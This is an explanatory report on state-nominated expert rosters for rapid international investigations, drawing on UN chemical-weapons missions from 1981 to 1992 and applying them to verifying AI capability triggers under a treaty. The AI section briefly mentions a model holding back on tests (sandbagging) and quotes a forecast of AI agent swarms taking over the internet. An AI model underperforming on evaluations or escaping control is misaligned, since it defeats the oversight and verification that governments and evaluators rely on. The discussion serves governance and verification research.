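# State-nominated expert rosters for rapid international investigations

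## What an expert roster is and what a fast investigation asks of it

An expert roster is a list of people whom an international body has approved before any crisis and may call on to investigate an alleged violation. Bodies keep rosters when they have a duty to investigate but no inspectors of their own. In arms control, governments usually nominate the experts.

In a hypothetical case, a government writes to the UN Secretary-General that a neighbour's aircraft have sprayed a toxin over three border villages and that forty people are ill. The neighbour denies it and blames spoiled grain. Meanwhile, evidence is being lost as patients recover or die and rain washes the soil. The Secretary-General may send a team but has none on standby. Within days, someone has to find a toxicologist, a physician and a person who can take samples that a laboratory can later vouch for, make sure none of them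 has a stake in the answer, and get their employers to release them. Both governments, though hostile to each other, must then find the result credible.

The UN can investigate alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons through the Secretary-General's Mechanism. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes the Mechanism in *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* as "not a standing investigative body". Instead, member states nominate experts and laboratories, and UNODA keeps the list.

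Nomination means that a government puts a specialist forward, usually in a formal diplomatic note. The specialist normally keeps a job at home until called. Vetting means the checks on competence, conflicts of interest, health and trustworthiness that the body makes before it lists or deploys someone. Some of these checks go out of date. A virologist who had no conflict of interest in 2020 may be advising the accused ministry by 2026, so the body has to repeat part of the vetting when the call comes, when time is shortest. Activation covers everything between the arrival of an allegation and a team at work. Experts on a roster may not be available when needed, so some bodies run call-out exercises, contacting roster members to see who answers and who could go.

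### Four ways to staff an investigation

The most obvious alternative to a state-nominated roster is a standing inspectorate, whose members the international body employs full time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has one, and so does the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) has no standing inspectorate and relies on member states' experts who can come at short notice, a contrast its *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors* draws. Full-time inspectors train together, know the procedures and don't need another employer to release them. But the body must pay them even in years without an investigation, which is hard to justify to a finance committee if it expects only one a decade.

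Under secondment, a person works at the international body, often for months or years, while their own government remains their employer and pays their salary. The body gets skilled staff it could not afford to hire, but their careers depend on their home governments.

Finally, a body can choose experts to serve in their personal capacity, so they speak for themselves and take no instructions from a government. The UN's human rights rapporteurs work this way. According to GQUAL's *Special Procedures and Expert Mechanisms*, they are not UN personnel, receive no salary, and can stand as candidates without any state's nomination, although governments still play a part in appointing them. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts* reports that the UN's more recent scientific panel on AI drew its members from more than 2,600 candidates, and that they will serve in their personal capacity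 until February 2029.

These arrangements can overlap. "State-nominated" refers to who proposed the expert, "seconded" to who pays, and "personal capacity" to whom the expert speaks for. A government may nominate a chemist who then serves in a personal capacity, though the nomination may still influence the chemist's judgment.

Governments have good reasons to prefer rosters. Rosters cost less, because employers at home pay the experts' salaries and the international body pays for training, administration and the occasional deployment. A roster can also draw on every member state, so whichever state is accused, the body has a chance of assembling a team without nationals of the accuser or its close allies. A standing staff of thirty would struggle to offer that choice. Governments also keep control over who gets onto the list, though this is the feature most likely to trouble anyone who has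 to rely on the findings. A state that distrusts international inspectors can at least nominate people it knows, and it need not pay for a permanent office with an interest in finding work for itself.

### Five tests

The success of an expert roster depends on speed, competence, independence, acceptance by the accused state, and the protection of secrets. These should be assessed separately because a roster can do well on one and badly on another.

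A fast investigation needs a short time between the allegation and the team starting work, and finding experts takes up only part of that time. Someone in authority must also decide that the allegation deserves an investigation, the experts must agree to serve, their employers must release them, and the accused state must let the team in. A roster shortens the search and some of the vetting, but it has no effect on whether the state grants access.

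A team's competence depends on its mix of expertise. Five excellent microbiologists are a poor team if the investigation depends on analysing munition fragments. Recent practice also matters, as do skills that a distinguished laboratory career may never have required, such as interviewing frightened witnesses or keeping an unbroken record of who has held a sample.

Independence means that the experts reach their own conclusions. A state-nominated expert may depend on the nominating government for salary and promotion, and that government may have a strong view about the case. Distancing experts from governments also has drawbacks. The UN gives the experts who monitor its sanctions different contract terms from ordinary staff to protect their impartiality. Harvard Law School's *SBSCs Primer* (2024) records the complaint that these terms make it harder to hire the best people, and the worry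 that relying on the UN for support undercuts the experts' independence anyway.

A government can reject even a perfectly independent team. The accused state usually controls the site, the records and many of the witnesses. If it refuses entry, the investigators may have to rely on interviews across a border. If it lets them in and then disowns the result, the finding may persuade only those who already believed it. Having experts serve in a personal capacity does not guarantee that governments will accept them. Digital Watch reports that the United States voted against the appointments to the AI panel and objected strongly to its creation. The vote was 117 to 2, so the panel exists, but one of the countries whose companies lead the field does not accept it.

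An inspector who can recognise a violation can usually recognise other valuable information too, such as a commercial process in a chemical plant or the layout of an air base. Greater expertise therefore increases the risk to secrets, and the worry grows when a rival government nominated the inspector. Witnesses also need protection, particularly those who continue to live under the accused government.

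### What an AI capability finding would be

Arms control rosters supply experts to determine whether something happened, whereas some proposals for international control of AI would require experts to determine what a machine can do.

A capability trigger would be an agreed level of AI ability at which the parties must halt or limit training, the long, computing-heavy process that produces a model. A treaty might name the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, or to design a more capable successor without human help. A capability finding would be the formal conclusion that a particular AI system has or has not reached the trigger.

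OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which came out of a meeting of specialists from AI, aviation and nuclear power, notes that there is no universally accepted definition of thresholds and treats capability thresholds as levels of ability matched to safeguards. Under that usage, a developer whose model crosses a threshold adds safeguards and continues its work. A capability trigger, as used here, would stop or slow the work, so a developer or its government would have far more reason to contest a finding that the trigger had been met.

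A treaty can avoid the need to judge an AI's capabilities by limiting computing power instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, restricts the scale of training, which inspectors can in principle check by counting chips and hours. But the draft acknowledges that AI could keep improving through better algorithms, so it also restricts research. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the computing needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would make violations possible for more actors. A capability trigger directly targets what people are worried about, but someone has to judge whether an AI has met it.

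That person would want at least three kinds of evidence. Test results come first because they probably exist already, since the developer has set the model tasks and recorded how it did. A high score shows that the model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers asked badly or that the model held back. So it looks much harder to establish that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), thinks companies still need to invest in "scientifically valid" ways of testing, and that regulation will have less force without them.

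Investigators would therefore want access to the model itself to run their own tests, ideally on a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. How much access they would need is an open question. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Tabassi objects, again in Huamani and Chan, that such access stays voluntary and under company control until companies define these measures and publish them. Investigators acting under a treaty could hardly depend on voluntary access.

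Training records may matter the most of the three in a dispute. They would show how much computing and what data went into the model, and which versions the developer saved during training. Without them, a team could test a model thoroughly and never learn that a stronger one was stored on another machine.

Investigators of an AI model would also have to move quickly, but for a different reason than in the border villages, where the evidence decays. The model could improve or spread while the experts are still arranging their travel. Training may continue during the investigation, and once it ends, anyone who gets hold of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) can copy them. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if a catastrophically dangerous system already existed, governments would have to monitor even the running of AI models, down to small clusters of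 chips, and containment might prove prohibitively difficult. It would be far easier never to train the system. If that is right, a finding that arrives after training has finished has lost most of its value.

Nobody knows how much warning there would be. In September 2026, Amodei said that swarms of AI agents, programs that act on their own, could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Even if that forecast is wrong, the waits outsiders can now face for access are too long for a fast investigation. The European Union got access to Anthropic's most powerful model three months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). If a treaty halted training on suspicion alone, an innocent developer's government would also demand a quick answer, because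 every week of investigation would cost the developer dearly.

### The position in December 2026

No international agreement with a capability trigger is in force, but there are statements and proposals. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments recognised that they have a role in identifying the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without mitigation (quoted in CFG's *AI risk thresholds*). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal, proposes an international agreement on clear and verifiable limits.

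*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, is probably the official text that comes closest to a trigger. Twenty-two leaders signed it, none from the United States or China. It calls on UN member states to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", though convening states is much weaker than obliging them to stop.

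There have been more calls since then. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on 23 November to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A week later, Charter 97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), citing Politico, reported that EU ministers had proposed a global agreement on controlling AI development. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have done less. They agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). When their presidents met again in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control,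 according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Amodei's ranking of possible agreements by difficulty helps explain the gap. According to Huamani and Chan, he considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses the most feasible, followed by shared testing before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, with a general pause the hardest. A trigger that halts training would be one of the harder agreements to reach.

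The drafts that discuss inspectors tend to assume permanent ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the job to employees of a verification authority, which representatives of certain signatory countries might staff. Such an authority would need a well-funded treaty with broad support. The draft superintelligence treaty allows for a slower start, with confidence-building and transparency measures first, because the political will for the full agreement is missing. A new body at that stage would have few or no inspectors and might well have to borrow experts from governments.

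## Improvised UN investigations and the first lists of experts, 1967 to 1988

The United Nations had a list of fact-finding experts well before it investigated any chemical attack. In resolution 2329 of December 1967, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to prepare a register of experts "in legal and other fields", and asked each member state to nominate up to five of its nationals. A United Nations handbook on settling disputes, written in the early 1990s, records that 42 states sent in 189 names and that the register had not changed since November 1970. By the time of the handbook, many of those people must have retired or died.

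The handbook mentions no case in which anyone used the register, but it explicitly describes only an older list, a 1949 panel for inquiry and conciliation, as never used. The register's terms made use unlikely because only the states in a dispute could call on the experts, and they had to agree to do so. An accused government could therefore block an investigation before anyone had discussed whom to send.

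### South-East Asia and Afghanistan, 1980 to 1982

When governments began to allege chemical attacks in the late 1970s, the UN had no list of chemical weapons specialists. Many of the allegations came from Laos. The US Congressional Research Service (1983) described numerous reports of chemical and toxin attacks on highland villages of the Hmong people, and reports of battlefield use by Vietnamese troops in Kampuchea, now Cambodia. The United States published a compendium of such reports in August 1980. It also accused Soviet forces of such attacks in Afghanistan.

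In December 1980 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate with the help of a group of technical experts, whom he then had to recruit. The group reached Thailand in November 1981, about eleven months after the request and fifteen months after the American compendium. The accusation had also changed by then, because in September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had announced physical evidence of mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi.

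The experts never entered Laos, Kampuchea or Afghanistan, where the attacks had allegedly taken place, but interviewed refugees in neighbouring Thailand and Pakistan. A 1981 United Nations document, a letter disputing the American charges, quotes the group's admission that it had found no signs of chemical exposure in the people it interviewed, and presents this as support for the accused. But survivors of a real attack might have recovered in the months before they were interviewed, and those who had died would not have been among the refugees.

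The group visited Thailand again in 1982 but got no further. According to its conclusions, reproduced in a cable from the US Mission to the United Nations, the group could not state that the allegations had been proven, but it "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence" that someone might have used a toxic chemical in some instances, a finding both sides could quote. The biologist Matthew Meselson and others later argued that the "yellow rain" refugees had described was bee droppings. A team that had collected fresh samples in the villages might have settled the matter within weeks.

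### The first call for names

The General Assembly responded on 13 December 1982 with resolution 37/98 D. The BWC Secretariat's *Mechanisms Available to States Parties to Investigate the Alleged Use* (2004), a background paper for members of the Biological Weapons Convention, sets out its terms. The Secretary-General was to investigate when any member state brought him information about possible violations of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. He was to devise procedures with the help of consultants, compile lists of laboratories and experts "whose services could be made available at short notice", and choose his investigators from the listed experts.

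This dealt with one cause of the delay in South-East Asia, the need to find experts from scratch. It did much less to improve access, because the experts could still collect evidence on site only "with the co-operation of the countries concerned".

The Secretary-General first asked governments for names on 24 February 1983. By October, 25 states had supplied experts or laboratories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and three members of the Soviet bloc, though not the Soviet Union under its own name. Three more replies came in 1984, two of them from Canada and Spain, which had already answered. About 130 UN members had therefore nominated nobody. The consultants met twice in 1983, ran out of time, and finished their procedures only in October 1984, by which time the UN had already had to investigate.

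### Iran and Iraq, 1984 to 1988

Iran told the UN on 3 November 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, consulted Iraq, which wanted any mission tied to a wider Security Council resolution that Iran had rejected. He then proposed a mission that would examine war damage to civilian areas and hear both governments' positions on the conflict. The correspondence continued into 1984. Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations counts 15 further letters about chemical attacks before a team set out (*Annex to the letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d’affaires*, 2002).

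In the end Pérez de Cuéllar stopped waiting for the two sides to agree. In his covering note to the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984), he wrote that he had felt "duty-bound" to ascertain the facts. He cited the humanitarian principles of the UN Charter and the moral responsibilities of his office, and did not mention the 1982 resolution. He asked four specialists to go to Iran:

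- Gustav Andersson, a chemist at Sweden's National Defence Research Institute
- Manuel Dominguez, a Spanish army doctor and professor of preventive medicine
- Peter Dunn, a scientist in Australia's Department of Defence
- Ulrich Imobersteg, a colonel who headed the nuclear, biological and chemical defence division of the Swiss defence ministry

They served in their individual capacities, although all four had military or defence ministry posts at home.

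The team left Geneva on 12 March 1984 and was in the war zone two days later. At Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh, where Iraqi aircraft had reportedly attacked the previous morning, the team found an unexploded bomb leaking from around its fuse. Volunteers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards removed the fuse and drew off some of the liquid while the specialists watched, and the specialists packed the samples themselves. A paper test in Tehran indicated mustard gas, and laboratories at Umeå in Sweden and Spiez in Switzerland confirmed it. Dominguez also examined patients and found that 32 had a pattern of injuries that only blistering agents of this kind produce.

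The specialists' other finding, the nerve agent tabun, had a weaker chain of evidence. On 18 March, the day before they were due to leave, Iran urgently asked them to look at the results of an attack on 17 March. A Revolutionary Guard had collected the liquid that contained the tabun. The specialists asked for bomb fragments, but the Iranians said there was no time to bring any. More than forty casualties were still in the infirmary, and the team had time to examine six. All six showed signs of nerve agent poisoning, such as sweating, tremor and pinpoint pupils, so if Iran had supplied the tabun itself, it would also have had to poison its own soldiers.

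The specialists signed their report on 21 March, eight days after landing in Tehran. (Spiez's written analysis of the second sample is dated 22 March, so they presumably had the result by telephone.) They concluded unanimously that chemical bombs had fallen in the areas they inspected, but could not determine the extent of use. They did not name Iraq, because the Secretary-General had asked them only whether chemical weapons had been used, of what type and how widely. The UN Security Council took up the report at its *2524th Meeting* (1984) on 30 March. *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq–Iran War* (1984), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), judged that the team had "conclusively verified" one of the instances Iran had reported.

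*Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* describes the next investigation, in 1985, when Dominguez went alone to examine Iranian patients in European hospitals. He reported on 8 April that mustard gas had injured Iranian soldiers in March, and he thought hydrocyanic gas, a fast-acting poison, might also have been used. A full mission returned to Iran in February 1986 and this time named Iraq as the user. According to *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*, it found that Iraqi forces had used mainly mustard gas and sometimes nerve gas, and more intensively than before. The United Nations' *Report of the Mission Dispatched by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1986) is dated 12 March, two weeks after the team arrived.

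| Investigation | Where the experts worked | Date of report | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia and Afghanistan | Thailand and Pakistan, from November 1981 | November 1981, then late 1982 | Not proven, not ruled out |
| Iran, 1984 | Iran, 13 to 19 March | 21 March | Mustard gas and tabun |
| Iranian patients, 1985 | Hospitals in Europe | 8 April | Mustard gas, possibly hydrocyanic gas |
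| Iran, 1986 | Iran, 26 February to 3 March | 12 March | Repeated Iraqi use, mainly of mustard gas |

On 9 April 1987 Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, gave the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva a list of past Iraqi attacks, according to the CBW Events chronology. By May the UN specialists had reported again. They found that Iraq had repeatedly used chemical weapons and that civilians were now among the injured. They also saw Iraqi soldiers with chemical injuries but could not determine how they had been injured. The UN sent further missions to both countries in 1988.

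### Where the time went

The team arrived in Tehran 131 days after Iran's first allegation and took another eight days to investigate and report. About 94 per cent of the time had therefore passed before anyone examined a bomb. Most of the delay was due to diplomacy, so a list of experts could not have shortened it much.

That delay probably ruined the evidence for the original allegation. None of the patients had been exposed more than 18 days before the specialists examined them, so nothing the specialists saw dated from November 1983. They succeeded because the attacks had continued, including one the day before they reached the front. If Iraq had used gas once in the autumn and then stopped, the same team arriving on the same day might have written something closer to the South-East Asia report.

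Some evidence disappears too fast even for a team already in the country. *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, an article on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological weapons, describes the problem the 1986 team had with Iranian claims about hydrocyanic gas. Some of the reported victims had died quickly at the front. Others no longer had symptoms by the time they reached an infirmary. Their records showed treatment for cyanide poisoning, which is evidence of what the medics believed but does not establish what the gas was.

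The missions to Iran could reach fresh evidence because Iran, the accuser, controlled the sites and ran no risk of exposing itself by admitting them. It took them to the front, carried three bombs to Tehran for them to study and opened its hospitals. It could also choose what they saw, which is why their sampling of the first bomb matters so much. In Laos and Afghanistan, the accused governments or their allies held the sites, and the experts did not cross the border. An AI developer suspected of training a dangerous model would also hold the site, so that failed investigation is the closer precedent for access.

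### Did the 1983 list help?

The lists may have helped a little in choosing the four specialists. Andersson, Dominguez and Dunn could have come from them, since Sweden, Spain and Australia had all answered the 1983 call. Imobersteg almost certainly did not, because Switzerland had not replied and did not join the UN until 2002. Pérez de Cuéllar described the four only as eminent specialists in their fields and did not mention a list.

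The laboratories also had ties to the investigators. Andersson worked at the Umeå institute that analysed the samples, and Spiez belonged to the Swiss defence establishment, as did Imobersteg. People who know each other's laboratories can get a sample analysed overnight. The second sample reached Umeå at ten in the evening on 19 March, and the chemists had identified tabun by the next day. The arrangement reduced the investigation's independence somewhat, since Andersson's employer was checking his evidence, but the use of a second laboratory in another country largely made up for this.

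The UN then went back to people it knew. Dominguez worked for it again in 1985, and The Trench calls the 1986 mission the UN experts' second visit to Iran. The UN could call on such a small group quickly, and its members learned from each trip, but the arrangement depended on a few people staying healthy, available and acceptable to both sides. The group would have struggled if a second war had produced an allegation in the same month, or if the suspected weapon had been a disease, which none of these missions had to investigate. The case for a proper roster rests more on those possibilities than on the speed of the 1984 team.

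### The second call, 1987 and 1988

On 30 November 1987 the General Assembly renewed the Secretary-General's mandate in resolution 42/37 C, whose text opens the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989). He was to investigate reports from any member state, develop further guidelines, and keep lists of experts "provided by Member States". The 1982 text had not specified who would supply the experts, although the Secretary-General had turned to governments for them. The new resolution also dropped the instruction to pick investigators from the list and told him only to appoint experts, so he could keep calling on people like Andersson.

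The second request for names went out on 21 March 1988, five days after Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. Twenty-one states replied, about one UN member in eight and fewer than in 1983, despite four years of confirmed chemical warfare in between. The Soviet Union took part this time, as did Iraq, whose forces UN specialists had found to have used mustard gas. A list open to every government will include nominees from governments under suspicion. The main protection against sending them was the Secretary-General's freedom to choose.

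The Security Council added its support on 26 August 1988, just after the ceasefire between Iran and Iraq. According to UNODA's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*, resolution 620 encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate promptly when any member state brought him an allegation. The Council also decided that if anyone used chemical weapons again, it would immediately consider "appropriate and effective measures", taking his investigations into account. A finding could now lead more directly to a response, but the resolution did not oblige an accused state to let a team in. Six experts, including Andersson, had met in Geneva a week earlier to begin writing more detailed procedures.

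## The rules written for the Secretary-General's roster, 1988 to 1992

The six experts met in Geneva in August 1988, but could not finish in one session and met twice more in 1989. Esmat Ezz, a doctor and retired Egyptian major general, chaired the group. Anatoly Kuntsevich was a Soviet lieutenant general, and Peter Poptchev ran the disarmament section in Bulgaria's foreign ministry. Barbara Seiders was a physical scientist at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Pierre Canonne was chief pharmaceutical chemist of the French armed forces. The sixth was Gustav Andersson, the Swedish chemist who had investigated in Iran in 1984.

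The experts worked in their personal capacities and unanimously agreed on a set of guidelines, which the United Nations published in October 1989 as document A/44/561. A few years earlier, such a group would have struggled to agree. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against the 1980 and 1982 resolutions on investigating chemical attacks (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024, *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*), but the 1987 resolution passed without a vote. The General Assembly endorsed the guidelines by consensus in 1990. They still govern the Secretary-General's Mechanism, and the UN team in Syria worked under them in 2013 (United Nations, 2013).

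Most of the debate in Geneva concerned speed. The experts thought that investigators should go to the site whenever the evidence warranted it, and that any government should admit them if asked. They had no power to bind anyone, so they wrote every provision as a recommendation. In his covering note, the Secretary-General pointed out that the recommendations were the experts' own and that he could not judge all the technical points. The Assembly's endorsement gave the guidelines political weight, but its resolutions do not legally bind member states.

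### Getting onto the list

Governments nominate two kinds of member to the roster. Qualified experts may join a field team, and expert consultants advise the Secretary-General on assessing an allegation, choosing the team and reviewing its report.

In 1989 the form for nominating either kind of expert had eleven items. A government gave the person's name, job, contact details, education, languages, citizenship and experience, particularly of field investigations. It also stated whether the person could leave at short notice and stay away for long periods, and what equipment they could bring.

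UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures*, a 2007 revision, made the form more practical. Governments now attach the expert's CV and list any training in hazardous environments, protective equipment, the transport of dangerous goods and field epidemiology. They also report the expert's vaccinations and any health condition that might affect deployment, and the expert has a medical examination before going into the field. Governments must tell the Secretary-General if any of this information changes.

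The most useful addition is probably the 24-hour contact, someone in the expert's country "who can authorize deployment of the individual". Without one, the UN could lose a day finding the official who can release a willing expert. The item also shows that the nominating government makes the final decision on whether its expert travels.

The replies governments sent in 1989, before the form existed, suggest whom they had in mind. Bulgaria offered six qualified experts, three chemists and three physicians, all colonels or majors. Its two proposed consultants were diplomats, one of them Poptchev, who was still helping to write the rules. Italy sent six names, including two lieutenant colonels and two university chemists, with little more than an address for most of them. The Soviet Union named four laboratories, including its military academy for chemical defence. Military chemists were an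 obvious choice because few civilians had handled nerve agents, but choosing them meant that many of the people listed worked for defence ministries.

### Who checks the nominees

A government's nominees go onto the list without having to pass an assessment. The Secretary-General may evaluate their abilities with the help of the expert consultants, whom he is supposed to appoint partly for that purpose. The guidelines set no standard for the evaluation and do not specify what happens to a nominee who falls short. The consultants are also government nominees. The Secretary-General could, for example, have appointed Poptchev as a consultant and asked him to assess the Bulgarian colonels.

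The consultants are to organise calibration studies in which the designated laboratories analyse samples, to show the Secretary-General which of them can identify a known agent and which can detect an unfamiliar one. Only he receives the results, although a government that suspects a mistake can ask for a summary of the findings on its own laboratory. Nominated experts do not have to pass an equivalent test, such as a mock interview or a sampling exercise. Under the guidelines, they "may" be called to training, but listing does not depend on it.

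Neither the 1989 form nor the 2007 revision has an item on security clearance or requires a declaration of conflicts of interest. A CV might reveal that someone had worked in a weapons programme or advised one of the governments in a dispute, but nobody has to disclose this. Citizenship and current position are the only items that bear directly on independence, and no rule keeps nationals of the accusing or accused state off a team. Listings do not expire, so an expert could stay on the list long after leaving the laboratory if the government did not report the change.

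Some of these gaps would have been hard to fill in 1989. There was no security clearance that Washington, Moscow and Cairo would all have recognised, and more intrusive checks might have put off governments that were already slow to nominate. After 21 replies in 1988, the next round brought only seven, according to the United Nations disarmament yearbook for 1992. But a conflict-of-interest declaration would have taken almost no effort, and without one the Secretary-General had to discover any conflict himself.

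The confidentiality rules are also limited. Until the final report appears, the 1989 text bars experts from disclosing what they learn without the Secretary-General's permission. It does not restrict disclosure afterwards, when a military chemist may have returned to a defence laboratory at home. The 2007 revision added a confidentiality agreement covering everything an expert does for an investigation, but the appendices mention no penalty for breaking it.

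The roster has become more secret. In 1989 the UN printed the nominees' names in a General Assembly document, with office telephone numbers for some of the Italian nominees. According to Jakob and colleagues, UNODA now keeps the list confidential, partly for security and partly because some governments asked it to, and publishes only regional statistics. Confidentiality protects the experts from pressure, but it also prevents anyone, including an accused government, from checking in advance who might investigate.

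### From allegation to departure

A member state's report of an alleged attack should include the location, the weather, the type of weapon, the symptoms in people and animals, and any samples. The Secretary-General then considers whether the information is sufficient, conclusive and credible. If it isn't, he asks for clarification, which the reporting state should supply within 24 to 36 hours.

The Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours of receiving a report whether to investigate, and the team should leave within 48 hours of his decision. The rules qualify both targets with "if possible". If both are met, the team leaves within 72 hours of the allegation arriving. The targets are not quite consistent, because a government that takes 36 hours to answer questions uses up the 24 hours allowed for the decision. If the decision period restarts when the answers arrive, the total rises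 to 108 hours, or four and a half days.

| When | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Before any allegation | Governments nominate experts and laboratories; the Secretary-General appoints consultants, forms core teams and tests laboratories |
| Hour 0 | A member state reports an alleged attack |
| Within 24 to 36 hours, if the report is unclear | The reporting state supplies clarification |
| Within 24 hours of the report, if possible | The Secretary-General decides whether to investigate |
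| Within 48 hours of the decision, if possible | The team leaves, while the Secretary-General arranges access |
| On arrival | The team settles its programme with the host, visits the site, takes samples and interviews witnesses |
| As soon as possible after sampling | Samples travel to three laboratories, two of which begin work immediately |
| No fixed deadline | The team reports, the consultants review its work and the Secretary-General informs all member states |

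The time target covers only the period up to the team's departure. The rules set no target for arrival, laboratory work or the report, which the team should finish "as early as possible". The lack of a target is reasonable for the laboratory work, since nobody can predict how long it will take to identify an unknown poison.

UNODA's *Pre-mission planning*, another of the 2007 appendices, describes what has to happen in the 48 hours before departure. Experts assess the dangers at the site and write plans for sampling, interviews, logistics and command. The team members sign their agreements, try on protective equipment and get visas, and some may need extra training. Meanwhile, governments should deliver any equipment they have promised, also within 48 hours if possible.

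The guidelines try in two ways to make this less implausible. The Secretary-General is to identify core teams in advance, each with the right mix of specialities, so that their members can train together and he does not have to assemble a team from scratch. He is also to arrange with governments to contact listed experts directly, and to appoint them himself, although their governments must still release them.

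Once appointed, the experts have the legal status of experts on mission for the United Nations under a 1946 convention, which protects them from arrest and from legal action over what they say and do as part of the mission. The UN should pay their costs so that they keep their freedom of judgement, although the guidelines rely heavily on the nominating governments for equipment.

### Evidence and dissent

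The rules on samples are the strictest part of the guidelines. They address the weakness in the 1984 tabun evidence, which was that an Iranian Revolutionary Guard had collected it. The guidelines give the most weight to samples that the team takes itself and keeps in its custody throughout. Team members label each sample with a code and divide the material into three sets. Each set includes clean control samples that the laboratory cannot distinguish from the suspect ones, so a report of poison in a control reveals error or bias at the laboratory.

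All three sets of samples leave the country. Two laboratories analyse theirs first, and the third steps in only if their results are inconclusive or contradict each other. Someone from the team or the UN Secretariat should travel with the samples. The laboratory checks the seals, then opens the container in that person's presence. These precautions would make it difficult for one government to falsify a result through its own laboratory.

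The experts draw joint conclusions, which may include an estimate of the probability that the alleged attack took place. Anyone who disagrees can have a dissent recorded, and each expert may add a personal view. Otherwise, a single expert under pressure from home could delay the report or force the others to weaken it. Recording the dissent lets the others publish and leaves readers to judge the objection. However, a government could encourage its nominee to dissent so that a solid finding looks contested.

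### What the host controls

The guidelines do not compel a government to let the team in. They say that member states "should" grant rapid access and that the UN should call on them not to refuse. Jakob and colleagues connect this weakness to the Mechanism's main strength, which is that the Secretary-General can launch an investigation without the Security Council's approval, so none of its five permanent members can veto one. However, he has no authority to force an investigation on a country that does not want it.

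If the Secretary-General cannot secure safe access, he should inform all member states and give them his assessment of the allegation. He can then send the team to a neighbouring country, as happened in 1981. Failing that, he can evaluate whatever the accuser has supplied, making clear that nobody could verify it, and watch for a later chance to enter. A refusal therefore harms the accused government politically, but a government that expects an inspection to do more harm can still refuse.

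A host state that agrees to an investigation keeps considerable influence over it. It may attach an observer to the team, as long as the observer does not delay or disrupt the work. It can receive duplicates of the samples, which protects it against fabricated evidence. It also provides transport and security, identifies the victims, and supplies interpreters if the team has none.

The presence of the host's observer could be dangerous for witnesses. The team may interview anyone it considers necessary, but no rule bars the observer from the interviews, and the 1989 model questionnaire began with the witness's name, workplace and address. A villager who blamed the local army might have to do so through an army interpreter. Under the 2007 revision the team promises to treat interviews as confidential, but this does not protect witnesses if the host's own people were listening.

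### Mozambique, 1992

The guidelines had their first test in Mozambique, where the government was fighting the rebel movement RENAMO. On 16 January 1992, soldiers who had just passed through a deserted RENAMO base near the South African border saw a single explosion overhead and a cloud of dark smoke. About fifteen minutes later some of them began to fall ill. They reported great heat, severe thirst and chest pain, and some became too weak to walk or too confused to stay with their unit. The army later admitted 28 men to the military hospital in Maputo.

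Mozambique's government described the attack in a communiqué of 23 January, which its ambassador to the UN passed on (Afonso, 1992). On 27 January the government asked for a UN team. The United Nations' *Report of the Mission Dispatched by the Secretary-General* (1992) shows how far the process then departed from the timetable. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, asked for more information and learned the preliminary results of an investigation Swedish experts had carried out for Mozambique in February. On 13 March the government again pressed for a mission in writing. Boutros-Ghali appointed two experts on 18 March, and they reached Maputo on 23 March. He appointed a third the next day.

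The team arrived 56 days after the request, although the target was to depart within about three days. The host had wanted the team throughout, so refusal of access cannot explain the delay. The Secretary-General appointed no one for the first 51 days. He found his experts by contacting people and research institutions that had earlier offered to help, which suggests that no core team was on standby.

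The three experts were Sven-Åke Persson of Sweden's defence research establishment, Reiner Staub of a Swiss defence laboratory and J. P. Thompson of Britain's Chemical and Biological Defence Establishment. The group from which experts were drawn had hardly widened since 1984. Switzerland was not yet a UN member, so on a strict reading of the guidelines it could not have nominated Staub.

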